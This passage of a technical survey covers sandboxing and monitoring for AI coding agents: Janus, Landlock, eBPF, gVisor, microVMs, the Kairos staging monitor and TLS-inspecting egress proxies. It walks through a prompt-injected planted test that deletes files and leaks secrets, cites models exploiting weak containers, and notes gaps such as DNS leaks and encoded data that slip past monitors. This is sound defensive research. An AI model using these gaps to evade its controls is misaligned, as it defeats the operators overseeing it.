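When a process asks to create a directory, the supervisor in the manual's sample program creates it if the path is under /tmp/, tells the kernel to continue if the path is relative, and refuses all other requests. This is fine for a demonstration, but as a security policy it would be open to the race whenever a path was relative.

### What went wrong in Janus

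*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) is the classic account of these difficulties. It draws on several versions of Janus, a sandbox in which a kernel module suspended sensitive system calls while a separate program decided whether to allow them.

Some of the worst mistakes came from keeping a second copy of state the kernel already held. Janus recorded each network socket's type when a program created the socket, and later used that record to decide what the program could do with it. The record could become wrong because Janus did not track some of the calls that change which socket a file descriptor refers to. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had read it, yet nobody noticed the fault until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to get the socket's type from the kernel each time.

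File names caused similar trouble. The file a name refers to depends on the caller's current directory, its root directory and any symbolic links (files that point to other files) along the way. Janus at first resolved names itself and made errors, so Garfinkel moved that work into the kernel. Even a correct result can go out of date, because another process may change a link or move a directory between the check and the use. Copying the name to a safe place prevents changes to the name, but not to the links and directories that determine which file it refers to.

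Garfinkel tried to solve the link problem by banning operations. One version forbade links to restricted files, another forbade creating or renaming links, and a third refused to open links at all. Other operations on links or directories left a gap in each version. A process that may not open a file can also sometimes reach it indirectly, by getting its contents from a helper process that may open it or by receiving the file already open from another program.

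Blocking a system call can itself cause harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and make a system call to give them up. If a monitor blocks that call and the program ignores the error, the program keeps running with full rights. Other programs keep retrying a blocked call and hang.

The Janus module protected arguments by copying them into kernel memory before the decision and making the kernel use the copies. The code for this made up about a quarter of the module, which was under 2,000 lines. Janus still did not support multithreaded programs, which would rule out much of what a coding agent runs today. Research on the technique continues, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) again examines its pitfalls and possible solutions.

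The gap between check and use also occurs outside system calls. Rashidi describes a since-patched flaw in Claude Code that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

### Linux Security Module hooks

A check inside the kernel can run partway through a system call. Before the kernel opens or deletes a file, it copies the name into its own memory, follows any links and finds the file. It then calls a Linux Security Module (LSM) hook, a fixed place in the kernel's code where a security module can refuse the operation. SELinux and AppArmor, two long-established access control systems, use these hooks.

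The hook receives the kernel's record of the object, and the kernel then acts on that same object, so the security module does not have to resolve names itself. One hook can also cover several system calls that do the same thing. This avoids Janus's problems with copied state and most of its race conditions. It does not stop a process from using a more privileged helper to act for it, because the hook then receives the helper's request.

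### Landlock

Administrators normally set SELinux and AppArmor policies, but the Landlock security module lets any process restrict itself without special rights. Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026) that a process first lists the kinds of access it wants to control, such as deleting files or connecting to TCP ports. Landlock then forbids everything on the list unless a rule allows it for a given directory or port.

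Once a thread has applied these rules, it can tighten but not remove them, and its later children inherit them. An agent would usually run the test suite through a small launcher that restricts itself and then starts the tests. If the agent's shell can also start the tests without the launcher, the restriction has to apply to the agent's whole process instead.

A policy for the test run might look like this, leaving out some minor rights:

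```
/usr              read, execute
/work/repo        read, write, create, delete, execute
/work/tmp         read, write, create, delete
TCP port 443      connect
UDP port 53       send
all other file access and connections    refuse
```

Port 53 is for looking up host names, and port 443 is for downloading packages. The policy covers some of the rules an operator might want, but not others:

| Intended rule | Does the policy enforce it? |
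|---|---|
| Delete nothing outside the repository and the temporary directory | Yes |
| Read no personal files | Yes, if they are outside the listed directories |
| Keep one secret file in the repository unreadable | No |
| Connect only to the package registry | No, any host on port 443 is allowed |
| Download packages but upload nothing | No |
| Change only what the bug fix requires | No |

The secret file is a problem because Landlock grants access to a file if a rule for the file or any directory above it grants that access. A rule that grants access to the repository therefore covers everything inside, and the operator can't exclude one file. The operator would have to list the other files and directories separately or move the secret out of the repository.

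The port rule is broad because Landlock can't restrict connections by host. The sample HTTPS rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page specifies port 443 but has no field for a destination. Data can also leave through DNS lookups, as in the Claude Code case from the first section.

The policy stops the planted deletion. It also stops the leak if the configuration file is outside the listed directories, because the test can't open the file and so has nothing to send. Restricting what a process can read is often easier than deciding where it may send the data.

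Landlock checks read and write rights when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write. A file the launcher opened before restricting itself can stay usable, so the launcher should close any files the tests don't need.

The protection also depends on the kernel's version. Landlock arrived in Linux 5.13. The fourth version of its interface added rules for TCP ports, the ninth added rules for connections to local services through named sockets, and the tenth added rules for UDP ports. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach in which the program drops any rules the running kernel does not support. If Landlock is missing, the sample code prints an error and returns without restricting anything. This approach suits a developer who wants some protection against bugs in their own application. An operator confining an agent would do better to refuse to start it when the kernel does not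 support all the rules, because otherwise the same policy file gives different coverage on different machines.

### eBPF programs that observe and eBPF programs that refuse

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel, which first verifies that they are safe to run. Security products often advertise eBPF, but the name alone does not reveal whether a product can block anything. That depends on where its programs attach.

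An eBPF program attached to a tracepoint runs when an event occurs, such as the start of a system call, and can record the details. Its return value cannot block the call. The program can kill the process with a signal, but the call may already have taken effect by then. It is useful for an audit log, but it isn't an enforcement layer as defined in the first section.

An eBPF program attached to an LSM hook can block an operation. In an example from eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, a process requests a socket. The kernel calls the eBPF program at the hook for creating sockets, then proceeds if the program returns zero or blocks the request if it returns an error value. In the page's sample code, the program receives the kernel's record of a memory region and blocks a change to the region's access rights if the region belongs to the process's heap, where programs keep their working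 data. A seccomp filter would have received only an address, a length and the requested rights.

The administrator can also attach the program to one control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. If the framework starts the tests in their own control group, a rule can apply to them but not to the agent's editing tool, even if both run under the same user account. The return values are reversed in this mode, so zero refuses the operation and one allows it. A program copied from one mode to the other could therefore do the opposite of what its author intended.

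eBPF programs can keep counters and tables between events, which allows rules that Landlock lacks, such as a limit of ten deletions per run. The price is administrator rights. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) describes these programs as a way for privileged users to set policy for a whole system. An agent without such rights cannot unload them, but neither can a developer without such rights install them.

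All the mechanisms so far put the whole Linux kernel in the trusted computing base. Linux is far larger than the supervisor that Anderson considered too big to verify. Even if the hook is simple, a bug elsewhere in the kernel could let a process bypass it.

### ClawLess, from formal policy to system calls

Someone has to write the rules about files and sockets that the mechanisms above enforce. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a policy in a formal language and translating it into checks on system calls. The paper assumes that an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks and that hostile content will eventually turn it malicious.

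The policy is about entities, which are files, processes, sockets, devices and so on. It gives each entity e a set of permissions P(e, s) for each of three scopes s:

- Sandbox, for scripts that the agent downloads or writes;
- Agent, for the agent itself;
- Monitor, for the software that enforces the policy.

The permissions are Read, Write, Append, NoExecute and Visible. A scope with only Visible can refer to a file but not read it, which is how the policy treats credentials. To keep the agent away from a directory called /secure, an operator writes that P(e, Agent) = ∅ for every file e under that path. A general rule orders the scopes:

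P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

Lu and colleagues want downloaded scripts to run only in the sandbox, but their ordering doesn't let the sandbox hold a permission that the agent lacks. An Execute permission given only to the sandbox would break that rule. They instead use NoExecute, a permission that takes away the ability to run these scripts, and give it to the agent but not to the sandbox.

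A solver then checks a proposed configuration against the rules. If a developer lets the agent execute a script directly, the solver reports a violation. This check is what the paper means by a formally verified policy. It doesn't verify the code that enforces the policy, and it can't detect a missing rule. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the survey dealt with errors in writing the policy.

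To enforce the permissions, a compiler maps each one to system calls. Read permission is needed for the read call, for mapping a file into memory, and for sendfile, which copies data directly from a file to another file or a socket. Sendfile also needs Write permission on the destination.

At run time, a read by the agent goes through these steps:

1. An eBPF program runs at the start of every system call and reads the call's number.
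2. It jumps to the handler for that number.
3. The handler takes the file descriptor, the small number by which a process refers to an open file, and looks up the file's path in a table.
4. It checks the path and the other arguments against the policy.

The table of paths duplicates information that the kernel holds, and the paper doesn't explain how ClawLess keeps the table correct when descriptors change. Keeping a similar record led to errors in Janus. The eBPF program runs at a tracepoint, where it cannot stop the call, and the paper's sample code doesn't show what happens when the check fails. ClawLess also runs the agent on gVisor, a second kernel in user space that could refuse calls itself, but the paper doesn't describe how gVisor and the eBPF program work together. An LSM hook would have given the program the resolved file and let it refuse the call.

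The most interesting part of the policy is a rule about time. An agent that can read a sensitive file and write to an outside connection can leak the file, but it may have good reasons to do each separately. ClawLess therefore allows both until the agent reads the file, and afterwards forbids the agent to write to outbound sockets:

Read(sensitive file) at time t ⇒ no Write(outbound socket) after t

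This rule resembles Errico's email rule, but it is much broader because it blocks everything the agent sends over the network. Taken literally, it would also stop the many agents whose models run on a provider's servers, because the agent's software must send the model the file's contents to get the next action. An exception for the provider would keep these agents working, but the operator would have to accept that the provider receives the file.

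Lu and colleagues call eBPF's overhead minimal but report no measurements of it, and they do not test ClawLess against attacks. They also assume that the enforcing software has no vulnerabilities, though they concede that no such software exists. ClawLess is therefore best read as a worked design for translating policies.

### Effects that system calls do not reveal

Programs usually encrypt web traffic before they pass it to the kernel. A check on system calls can use the destination address, the port and the number of bytes, but it cannot read the request.

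Other processes and services can also act for the agent. When an agent deletes a database row, its process only sends a message to the database server, which deletes the row with its own system calls, perhaps on another machine. If the server is local, a rule can block the connection to it, but that also blocks harmless queries. The shared package service in the OpenAI incident was one such service.

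Finally, a system call does not include its purpose. When an agent writes to a source file, the call is the same whether the change fixes the bug, introduces a security hole or tidies up code that nobody asked it to touch. According to Rashidi, one study measured harmless but unrequested actions, such as this tidying, at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts, and none of the surveyed work on access control addressed them. Tools such as AgentSight try to infer the purpose by matching kernel events to the agent's exchanges with its model.

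### The pull request and the planted test

How much of the running example reaches a check in the kernel depends on the mechanism:

| Mechanism | Deleting the outside file | Reading the configuration file | Posting it to the outside host | Opening the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | A deletion, with the name hidden behind an address | An opening for reading, with the name hidden behind an address | Creation of an internet socket | Creation of an internet socket |
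| Landlock | A deletion in a given directory | A reading in a given directory | Connection to port 443 | Connection to port 443 |
| eBPF on LSM hooks | The file and the process | The file and the process | Network address and port | Network address and port |

Landlock and eBPF can both stop the deletion. They can also both stop the leak by blocking reads of the configuration file, if the tests don't need it.

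If the tests do need network access, a kernel rule can only check the connection. An eBPF rule could allow the code host's network addresses and refuse all others, but services change their addresses, and unrelated sites on a large hosting platform may share one. Checking the pull request in the kernel is even less useful than checking it at the tool call, because the agent's software opens an encrypted connection to the code host and sends some bytes whether it is creating a pull request, merging the change or deleting the repository.

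## Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A sandbox can keep an action from having an effect by leaving out its target. If the test suite runs in a container with only the repository and the test tools inside, the planted test can still make a system call to delete the outside file, but the call fails because there is no file at that path, so the operator doesn't need a rule about deletions to protect it.

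Isolation shrinks E, the set of possible effects defined in the first section, whereas a check such as Landlock's leaves E unchanged and tries to stop the forbidden effects. An effect that the agent cannot cause needs no event and no decision, so its legibility doesn't matter. The drawback is that isolation admits or excludes whole objects. Once the operator puts a writable directory or a network connection inside the sandbox, the agent can do anything with it that a directory or a connection allows.

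### Ordinary containers

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with their own view of the machine, which the kernel builds from namespaces. A mount namespace provides a separate file tree, a process namespace provides a separate list of processes, and a network namespace provides separate interfaces and addresses. Docker and similar tools fill the file tree from a prepared image and add any host directories the operator chooses to share. If the network namespace has no outside interface, a process in it can't reach another machine, whatever call it makes. The kernel also uses control groups to limit a container's processor time and memory. These limits stop a runaway test suite from taking resources that other programs need, but they don't restrict which files it changes.

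The host kernel enforces all of this, and it also handles the container's ordinary system calls. *Introduction to gVisor security* therefore describes such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". The software that starts containers can also have flaws. Rashidi's survey describes one, since fixed, in runc, the program that starts most Docker containers. runc left open a file descriptor for a host directory, which a crafted container could use to reach the host's files. The survey also covers SandboxEscapeBench, in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses planted in containers. This shows that a model can exploit a badly configured container, but not that it can escape from a sound one.

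### Opening one file in gVisor

gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Google uses for some of its own services, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go that reimplements Linux's system calls, file systems and network stack. It never passes a container's system call straight to the host, so a program in the container can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

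Suppose a test opens a source file in a repository that the operator has mounted from the host:

1. The test process makes the system call. A seccomp filter stops it and the host kernel sends the process a signal, which hands control to gVisor. gVisor's *Platform Guide* calls this method Systrap.
2. The Sentry reads the arguments, including the file's name, and looks up the path in its own record of the container's files.
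3. If it needs the host's copy, the Sentry asks the host kernel to open the file relative to a descriptor for the mounted directory. A separate process, the Gofer, gave the Sentry that descriptor when the sandbox started.
4. The Sentry adds the open file to its own table and returns a descriptor number to the test.

In step 3, the host kernel refuses any request from the Sentry that would follow a symbolic link. This check and the Gofer's choice of descriptors together keep a planted link from leading to files outside the mounted directories. Such links defeated several versions of Janus.

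In gVisor's earlier design, the Gofer opened every file on the Sentry's behalf. Letting the Sentry open files directly more than doubled the speed of a call that reads file metadata and cut the running time of more realistic workloads by 12%, according to gVisor's post on the change (2023). But this gave the Sentry the Gofer's file privileges, so containing a compromised Sentry depends more on Linux's mount isolation and less on a strict system call filter. gVisor's *Filesystem* page explains how to restore the stricter setup.

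The Sentry handles many system calls without making a call to the host kernel. When a program requests its process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own table. When a program waits for data from another process in the sandbox, the Sentry may make a host call to suspend a thread, but this differs from the call the program made. Programs in the container can start other programs and open connections, but in most configurations the Sentry is not allowed to do either on the host.

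To escape gVisor, an attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. Lu and colleagues count 37 published Docker vulnerabilities in ten years, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 for severity, and one vulnerability for systems like gVisor. Such counts also depend on how many people use a product and look for its flaws. But a prompt-injected agent may have no reason to escape, because the files it can damage are often the ones the operator mounted for its work.

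### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the processor confines it. System calls go to this guest kernel. Control passes to the hypervisor, the host software that runs the machine, only on certain events, such as when the guest uses a virtual disk or network card. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker to give each agent job its own microVM, which boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The host decides which communication channels the guest has. This helps coverage because an operator has a short, fixed list of channels to check instead of hundreds of system calls. But a plain virtual disk handles numbered blocks, which are even less legible than file operations. To check changes by file name, the host has to share a directory through a file service instead.

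The hardware boundary also makes virtual machines less convenient. According to *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026), Tencent chose gVisor partly because microVMs need bare-metal hosts, whereas gVisor runs inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. Some cloud providers allow one virtual machine to run inside another, but it is slower. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of whether a developer's usual tasks still worked. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. SideKernel's developers also designed the benchmark, and they note that some of the other products serve different purposes.

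### What isolation costs

Programs in gVisor calculate and access memory at full speed because their instructions run directly on the processor. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the slowdown to system calls, files and networking. Its measurements come from Google Cloud n1-standard-4 machines, mostly using an old interception method that was slower than Systrap. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021) reports that interception added about 800 nanoseconds to a system call, while a native call took about 70. Young, Zhu and colleagues had examined these costs earlier in a peer-reviewed study. Edera, which sells a competing product, cites a 2019 USENIX measurement that found system calls 2 to 11 times slower than native. These figures predate both Systrap and direct file access.

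A slow system call hardly matters if the agent spends most of its time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that run in gVisor on Kubernetes and call models on Amazon's cloud. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower, but a model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. *Airlock* (2026) measured the agent OpenClaw with and without a virtual-machine sandbox. The sandbox raised the average local tool call from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds, with no change for disk-heavy tasks and a 39% increase for network-heavy ones. Model calls took over 70% of the total time in both cases.

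Model time is a poor baseline for judging sandbox overhead when an agent starts many short programs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are disproportionate for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Its sandbox uses unprivileged kernel features and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, but it has no second kernel between the program and the host.

For a coding agent, compatibility may matter more than speed, because a test that fails only in the sandbox can lead the agent to look for a bug that doesn't exist. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 software tasks from ten datasets both in gVisor and in ordinary containers.

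| | Ordinary containers | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith (38,513 tasks) | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (89 tasks) | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

Some failures came from Linux features that gVisor lacked or implemented incorrectly. One such error made an idle terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core. Other failures came from bugs in the projects themselves. One Gradle build deleted and wrote to the same directory in parallel. It failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container, and more often in gVisor, where slower system calls made the two operations more likely to collide.

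Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor barely reduces correctness, which seems right for the projects they tested. But they measured the repairs on the same tasks they had used to find the faults, so an operator with different projects might see a gap closer to the earlier 1.6 points.

### What the Sentry can record

The Sentry carries out every system call in the container, so it can also report them. The documentation for its monitoring package, pkg.go.dev's *seccheck* (2025), lists 973 trace points. The report for opening a file can include the path, the process and its working directory, whereas a seccomp filter gets only a memory address for the path. The Sentry sends the reports to a process outside the sandbox that the agent cannot reach.

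A monitor in the host kernel records far less of a gVisor container's activity, because most of the container's system calls never reach that kernel. InfoQ's *falco supports gvisor* (2022) explains that the security monitor Falco, which normally uses a kernel module or eBPF, could not monitor gVisor containers until its developers connected it to the Sentry's reports. An operator who moves an agent into gVisor and keeps the old host monitor may therefore lose most of the log. ClawLess would have the same problem if its eBPF program ran on the host kernel, because the program would receive the Sentry's calls instead of the agent's.

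The reports arrive asynchronously, so an action may be over before the monitor receives the report, and the Sentry drops reports if the receiver stops responding. The package's interface lets code inside the Sentry refuse a call, but of the two receivers it lists, one forwards reports and the other discards them. An operator who wants to block calls this way would have to add code to the Sentry, and so to the trusted computing base. Even then, the reports would not include the contents of encrypted web requests.

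### Holding an effect before deciding

Isolation also lets an agent act without yet changing anything outside the sandbox. A container's file system has a read-only lower layer and an upper layer that holds the container's changes. When Docker destroys a container, it discards the upper layer. *Sandlock* lets a user preview the captured changes and then keep or discard them, while *Tracekit Box* makes a decision about each file before the file returns to the host. Rashidi describes a related project, YoloFS, whose developers read 290 reports of agents misusing files. They found that users typically had to choose between unrestricted access and constant requests for approval, and proposed staging changes as an alternative.

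*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses staging to postpone the security decision. In its example, an agent sets up a repository by following an online guide that includes a pre-commit hook, a script that runs before each commit. Legitimate guides include such hooks too, but this one also sends the user's private key to an attacker. If the monitor allowed every pre-commit hook, it would let this attack through, but refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work.

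Kairos writes the hook to a copy of the directory that only the agent can use. The agent keeps working and makes a commit, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send the key, but the policy blocks it. A reviewer sees both the hook and the attempted leak, and discards the hook before it reaches the user's real directory.

The agent runs unmodified in a microVM, and Kairos checks its file operations and web requests on the host. For each effect, the policy asks:

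1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the destination or command, come from a source the operator trusts?
3. May the data it carries go to that destination?

If the answers to the last two questions are yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision to the reviewer, by default a second language model. The reviewer receives the user's task, the deferred effects, the events that led to them and the origin of their values. It can release deferred effects but cannot override a refusal.

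Kairos traces where a value came from by comparing it with text the agent has received, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The comparison fails if the agent encodes a secret before sending it, so Hempel and colleagues assume that an injected agent does not disguise data. Against an agent that does, they claim only that nothing leaves the microVM unless Kairos releases it. Even this holds only if the hypervisor, host and monitor are correct, the microVM has no other exits, and the model's provider is honest.

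### Which effects can wait

| Effect | What Kairos does |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file in the shared working directory | Stages the change, then merges or discards it |
| Request that changes something on an outside service | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Request that fetches information | Decides before sending, because the agent needs the answer |
| Request to the model's provider | Logs and releases it |
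| Text reply to the user | Releases it |

A fetch can leak data in its address, and Kairos has to decide on it without later evidence. Requests that change something are also awkward if the agent needs the real reply. For instance, an agent that creates a pull request needs the number in the reply to add a comment. Kairos must settle the held request before anything based on the stand-in reply leaves the microVM.

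The prototype can hold only one group of connected effects at a time, so another effect that needs a separate hold forces an early decision. After a refusal, Kairos can restore the files but not the model's context, which may still contain a reply to a request that was never sent. Kairos therefore notifies the agent that the action did not happen.

### Why holding enforces more rules

Hempel and colleagues draw on two results about monitors. In one, Schneider showed that a monitor that can only allow actions or stop the program can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that is broken at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation. "Send nothing outside after reading the secret file" is a safety property because the first forbidden transmission breaks it permanently.

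Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor that can also suppress an action and insert it later enforces strictly more. Let w be the writing of a hook and c a later event that clears it, and suppose the rule accepts the sequence (w, c) but not w alone. When w arrives, a monitor that can only allow or stop has two options:

- It allows w. If c never comes, the result is w alone, which breaks the rule.
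- It stops the program. If c would have come, the monitor has blocked an acceptable sequence.

A monitor that can hold actions outputs nothing when w arrives, then outputs w followed by c if c arrives. The rule isn't a safety property because a later c repairs what would otherwise be a violation.

The theory assumes that the monitor can recognise c. In Kairos, c is a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. The program must also be able to reach c while w is on hold, and the staged files and stand-in replies are meant to allow this.

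### How well Kairos worked

The main test used AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Detector for injected text | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
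| Spotlighting | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Progent, a policy on tool calls | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL, a program fixed before the task starts | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing all deferred effects | No measurable change from 2.7% | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The last row suggests that the policy stops the attacks, while deferral and the reviewer recover the useful work. But Hempel and colleagues switched both off together, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of waiting for evidence from that of asking a second model. The policy released 83% of harmless effects by itself, and the reviewer wrongly refused only one of the rest.

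On AgentDyn, whose tasks can't be fully planned at the start, attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%. Task completion under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps depended on held effects. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. In AutoDojo, where an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. The successful attacks used tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who knew the reviewer's design might do better.

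None of these attacks went through the microVM. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that gave Kairos the name and arguments of each tool call. They also declared in advance which tools were reversible. A deployed Kairos would have only file operations and web requests to judge. The results are therefore good evidence that the policy and reviewer work when actions are as easy to interpret as tool calls, but weaker evidence that the deployed system would work. They also come from a single run of each configuration.

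In tests, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each operation on 4-kilobyte files and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request. The reviewer's model calls increased token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% under attack.

### The planted test inside a sandbox

If a container shares only the repository with the host, the planted test can't delete the host's file outside the repository. If the container's image has a file at the same path, the test deletes only that file. The test also can't leak the configuration file unless that file is in the repository. In that case, the operator can prevent the leak by giving the container no network access. But then the test suite can't download its packages, so the operator has to install them beforehand or allow a connection that the planted test can also use. gVisor and microVMs make escape harder, but the operator still has to choose between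 these two options.

Kairos could stage a deletion inside the repository and discard it later. It would defer posting the configuration file if the policy didn't name the outside host, and the reviewer would then have to recognise that running the tests doesn't require sending that file anywhere.

For the pull request, a container can only allow or block a connection to the code host. Kairos decrypts the outgoing request, so it can compare the repository and branch with the ones in the user's task. If they don't match, it can hold the request while the agent continues, as long as the agent's next step doesn't need the pull request's number.

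## The network egress proxy

If a test suite needs the network, the operator can send all outbound traffic through an egress proxy outside the sandbox instead of allowing an unrestricted connection. The rules the proxy can enforce depend on how much of the traffic it reads.

### Addresses, names and requests

A proxy or firewall that reads only IP addresses and ports can do little more than a kernel rule, and it has the same trouble when services change addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, therefore requires rules for outside services to use host names.

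A proxy can usually get the host name without decrypting anything. A program configured to use the proxy asks it for a tunnel to a named host. Other programs normally still send the name unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection (the encryption behind HTTPS), in a field called the server name indication (SNI). In both cases the program supplies the name. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that a proxy relying on this name may let code reach hosts outside the list, because the encrypted request may be for a different site. According to Anthropic, the proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox relies on this name.

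The proxy also has to turn the name into an address, which can create another gap between check and use. *Tracekit Box* looks up the name once, refuses addresses that belong to internal networks or the host, and connects to the address it checked.

If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can read each request's method, full web address and body.

| What the proxy reads | Example of a rule | What the rule cannot tell apart |
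|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Connect only to these addresses | Different sites at one address |
| Host name | Connect only to the package registry | Downloads from the registry and uploads to it |
| Method, web address and body | Only download, and only from these paths | An ordinary download and one whose web address carries hidden data |

Decryption also changes how often the proxy can decide. A proxy that reads only names decides once per connection, but a program can send many requests over one connection, and a harmless one may come first. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, checks every request inside the encrypted connection. Its policies are ordered lists of rules on host, path and method, with a refusal at the end. A policy of this kind for the coding agent might look like this, leaving out the rule for uploading its branch:

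```
package registry   GET    any path           allow
code host          GET    /team/app/*        allow
code host          POST   /team/app/pulls    allow
model provider     POST   /messages          allow
everything else                              refuse
```

The third line lets the agent create a pull request but not merge it or delete the repository, provided the code host uses different methods or paths for merging and deleting. Some services accept every operation at a single web address, so rules for them have to check the request body.

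### How a proxy decrypts traffic

TLS is meant to prevent anyone between a program and a server from reading their traffic. The server presents a certificate that links its name to a public key. The program accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority (CA) that it trusts has signed it. To read the traffic, the operator adds another authority:

1. The operator creates a CA, installs its certificate in the sandbox's trust store (the list of authorities that programs there accept) and keeps its private key outside.
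2. A program in the sandbox starts an encrypted connection to the code host, but the connection goes to the proxy.
3. The proxy reads the code host's name from the SNI field, makes a certificate for that name and signs it with the CA's private key.
4. The program finds a signature from a trusted authority and completes the connection with the proxy.
5. The proxy decrypts the request and applies its rules.
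6. If the rules allow the request, the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the real code host, forwards the request and returns the reply.

The program can no longer check the code host's real certificate, so the proxy must check it in the last step. Otherwise, another server could impersonate the code host.

### Cloudflare's outbound Workers

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a commercial service that works this way. Cloudflare rents out sandboxes for agents and lets operators write outbound Workers, small JavaScript programs that act as the egress proxy. These Workers run on the same machine as the sandbox, but outside it. When code in the sandbox makes a web request, Cloudflare passes the request to a Worker, which can log, change, refuse or forward it. A few lines of code can refuse every method except GET. The Worker can also add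 secrets to requests. It receives the sandbox's identifier, so operators can set different rules for different sandboxes.

Each sandbox has its own short-lived CA, whose private key never leaves the helper process that serves that sandbox. If all sandboxes shared one CA, anyone who stole its key could impersonate any website to all of them.

Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* gives the order in which the rules apply:

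1. Cloudflare refuses the request if its host is on the denied list.
2. If there is an allowed list, Cloudflare refuses any host that is not on it.
3. A handler written for that host decides on the request. If there is none, a general handler decides.
4. If no handler applies, the request goes out if its host is on the allowed list or the container has general internet access. Otherwise, Cloudflare refuses it.

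By default, Cloudflare's ordinary containers have internet access, and their handlers don't receive HTTPS requests until the operator turns on interception and makes the container trust the CA. Handlers never receive traffic on ports other than 80 and 443, so it goes out unchecked when internet access is on. If the operator turns access off, Cloudflare blocks this traffic except for DNS lookups to its own servers. This prevents a program from contacting a DNS server of its choice, but DNS servers normally forward lookups, so data may still leave as it did in the Claude Code case.

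An operator can also change the rules while the sandbox is running. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a sandbox copies a repository and installs its packages with access to two hosts, then loses all web access. In the case of the planted test, the operator could let the packages install and then cut off access before the tests run, as long as the tests don't need the network.

An open connection may outlast the rule that allowed it. Saltzer and Schroeder raised the same problem about stored results of earlier checks. When rules change, Cloudflare applies the new ones to later requests on connections that are already open. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* closes all connections opened under the old policy before it confirms the change. A proxy that can't read individual requests also has to close the connections.

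### Where decryption fails or does harm

Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key for their server. They reject the proxy's certificate even if the operator's CA is in the trust store. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes sandboxes for training agents, calls strict pinning incompatible with interception. Other programs have their own trust stores, and the operator has to add the CA to each one. These failures stop the program from connecting, which blocks useful work but doesn't let uninspected traffic through. If the operator exempts the host to get the program working again, the proxy can check only the host's name.

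Protocols other than HTTP also limit what the proxy can read. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a checker for coding agents that receives only the host and port of a plain TCP connection, such as one to a database. *Tracekit Box* allows connections without TLS only if the allowlist names the port as well as the host. HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over UDP instead of TCP. In its guide *inspect sandbox traffic with mitmproxy*, the sandbox vendor Freestyle blocks UDP on port 443 so that programs fall back to a version that the proxy can read.

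When decryption works, the proxy can read passwords, session cookies and private messages, as well as the source code that the agent sends to its model. The trusted computing base then has to keep this data confidential in addition to enforcing the rules. Careless logging could expose the private data of every sandbox behind the proxy.

*Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) proposes reading the content without decrypting the connection. An eBPF probe copies the data that a program passes to its TLS library for encryption. A classifier scores the copy, and a separate process holds back the encrypted data until the score arrives. The TLS connection still runs to the real server with its real certificate, so pinning shouldn't be an obstacle. But the classifier still reads the private content, and each type of TLS library needs a suitable probe. Gopalakrishna demonstrated the method on three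 types with a placeholder classifier, which shows that the system can hold back a request but not that it can recognise a leak.

### Forcing traffic through the proxy

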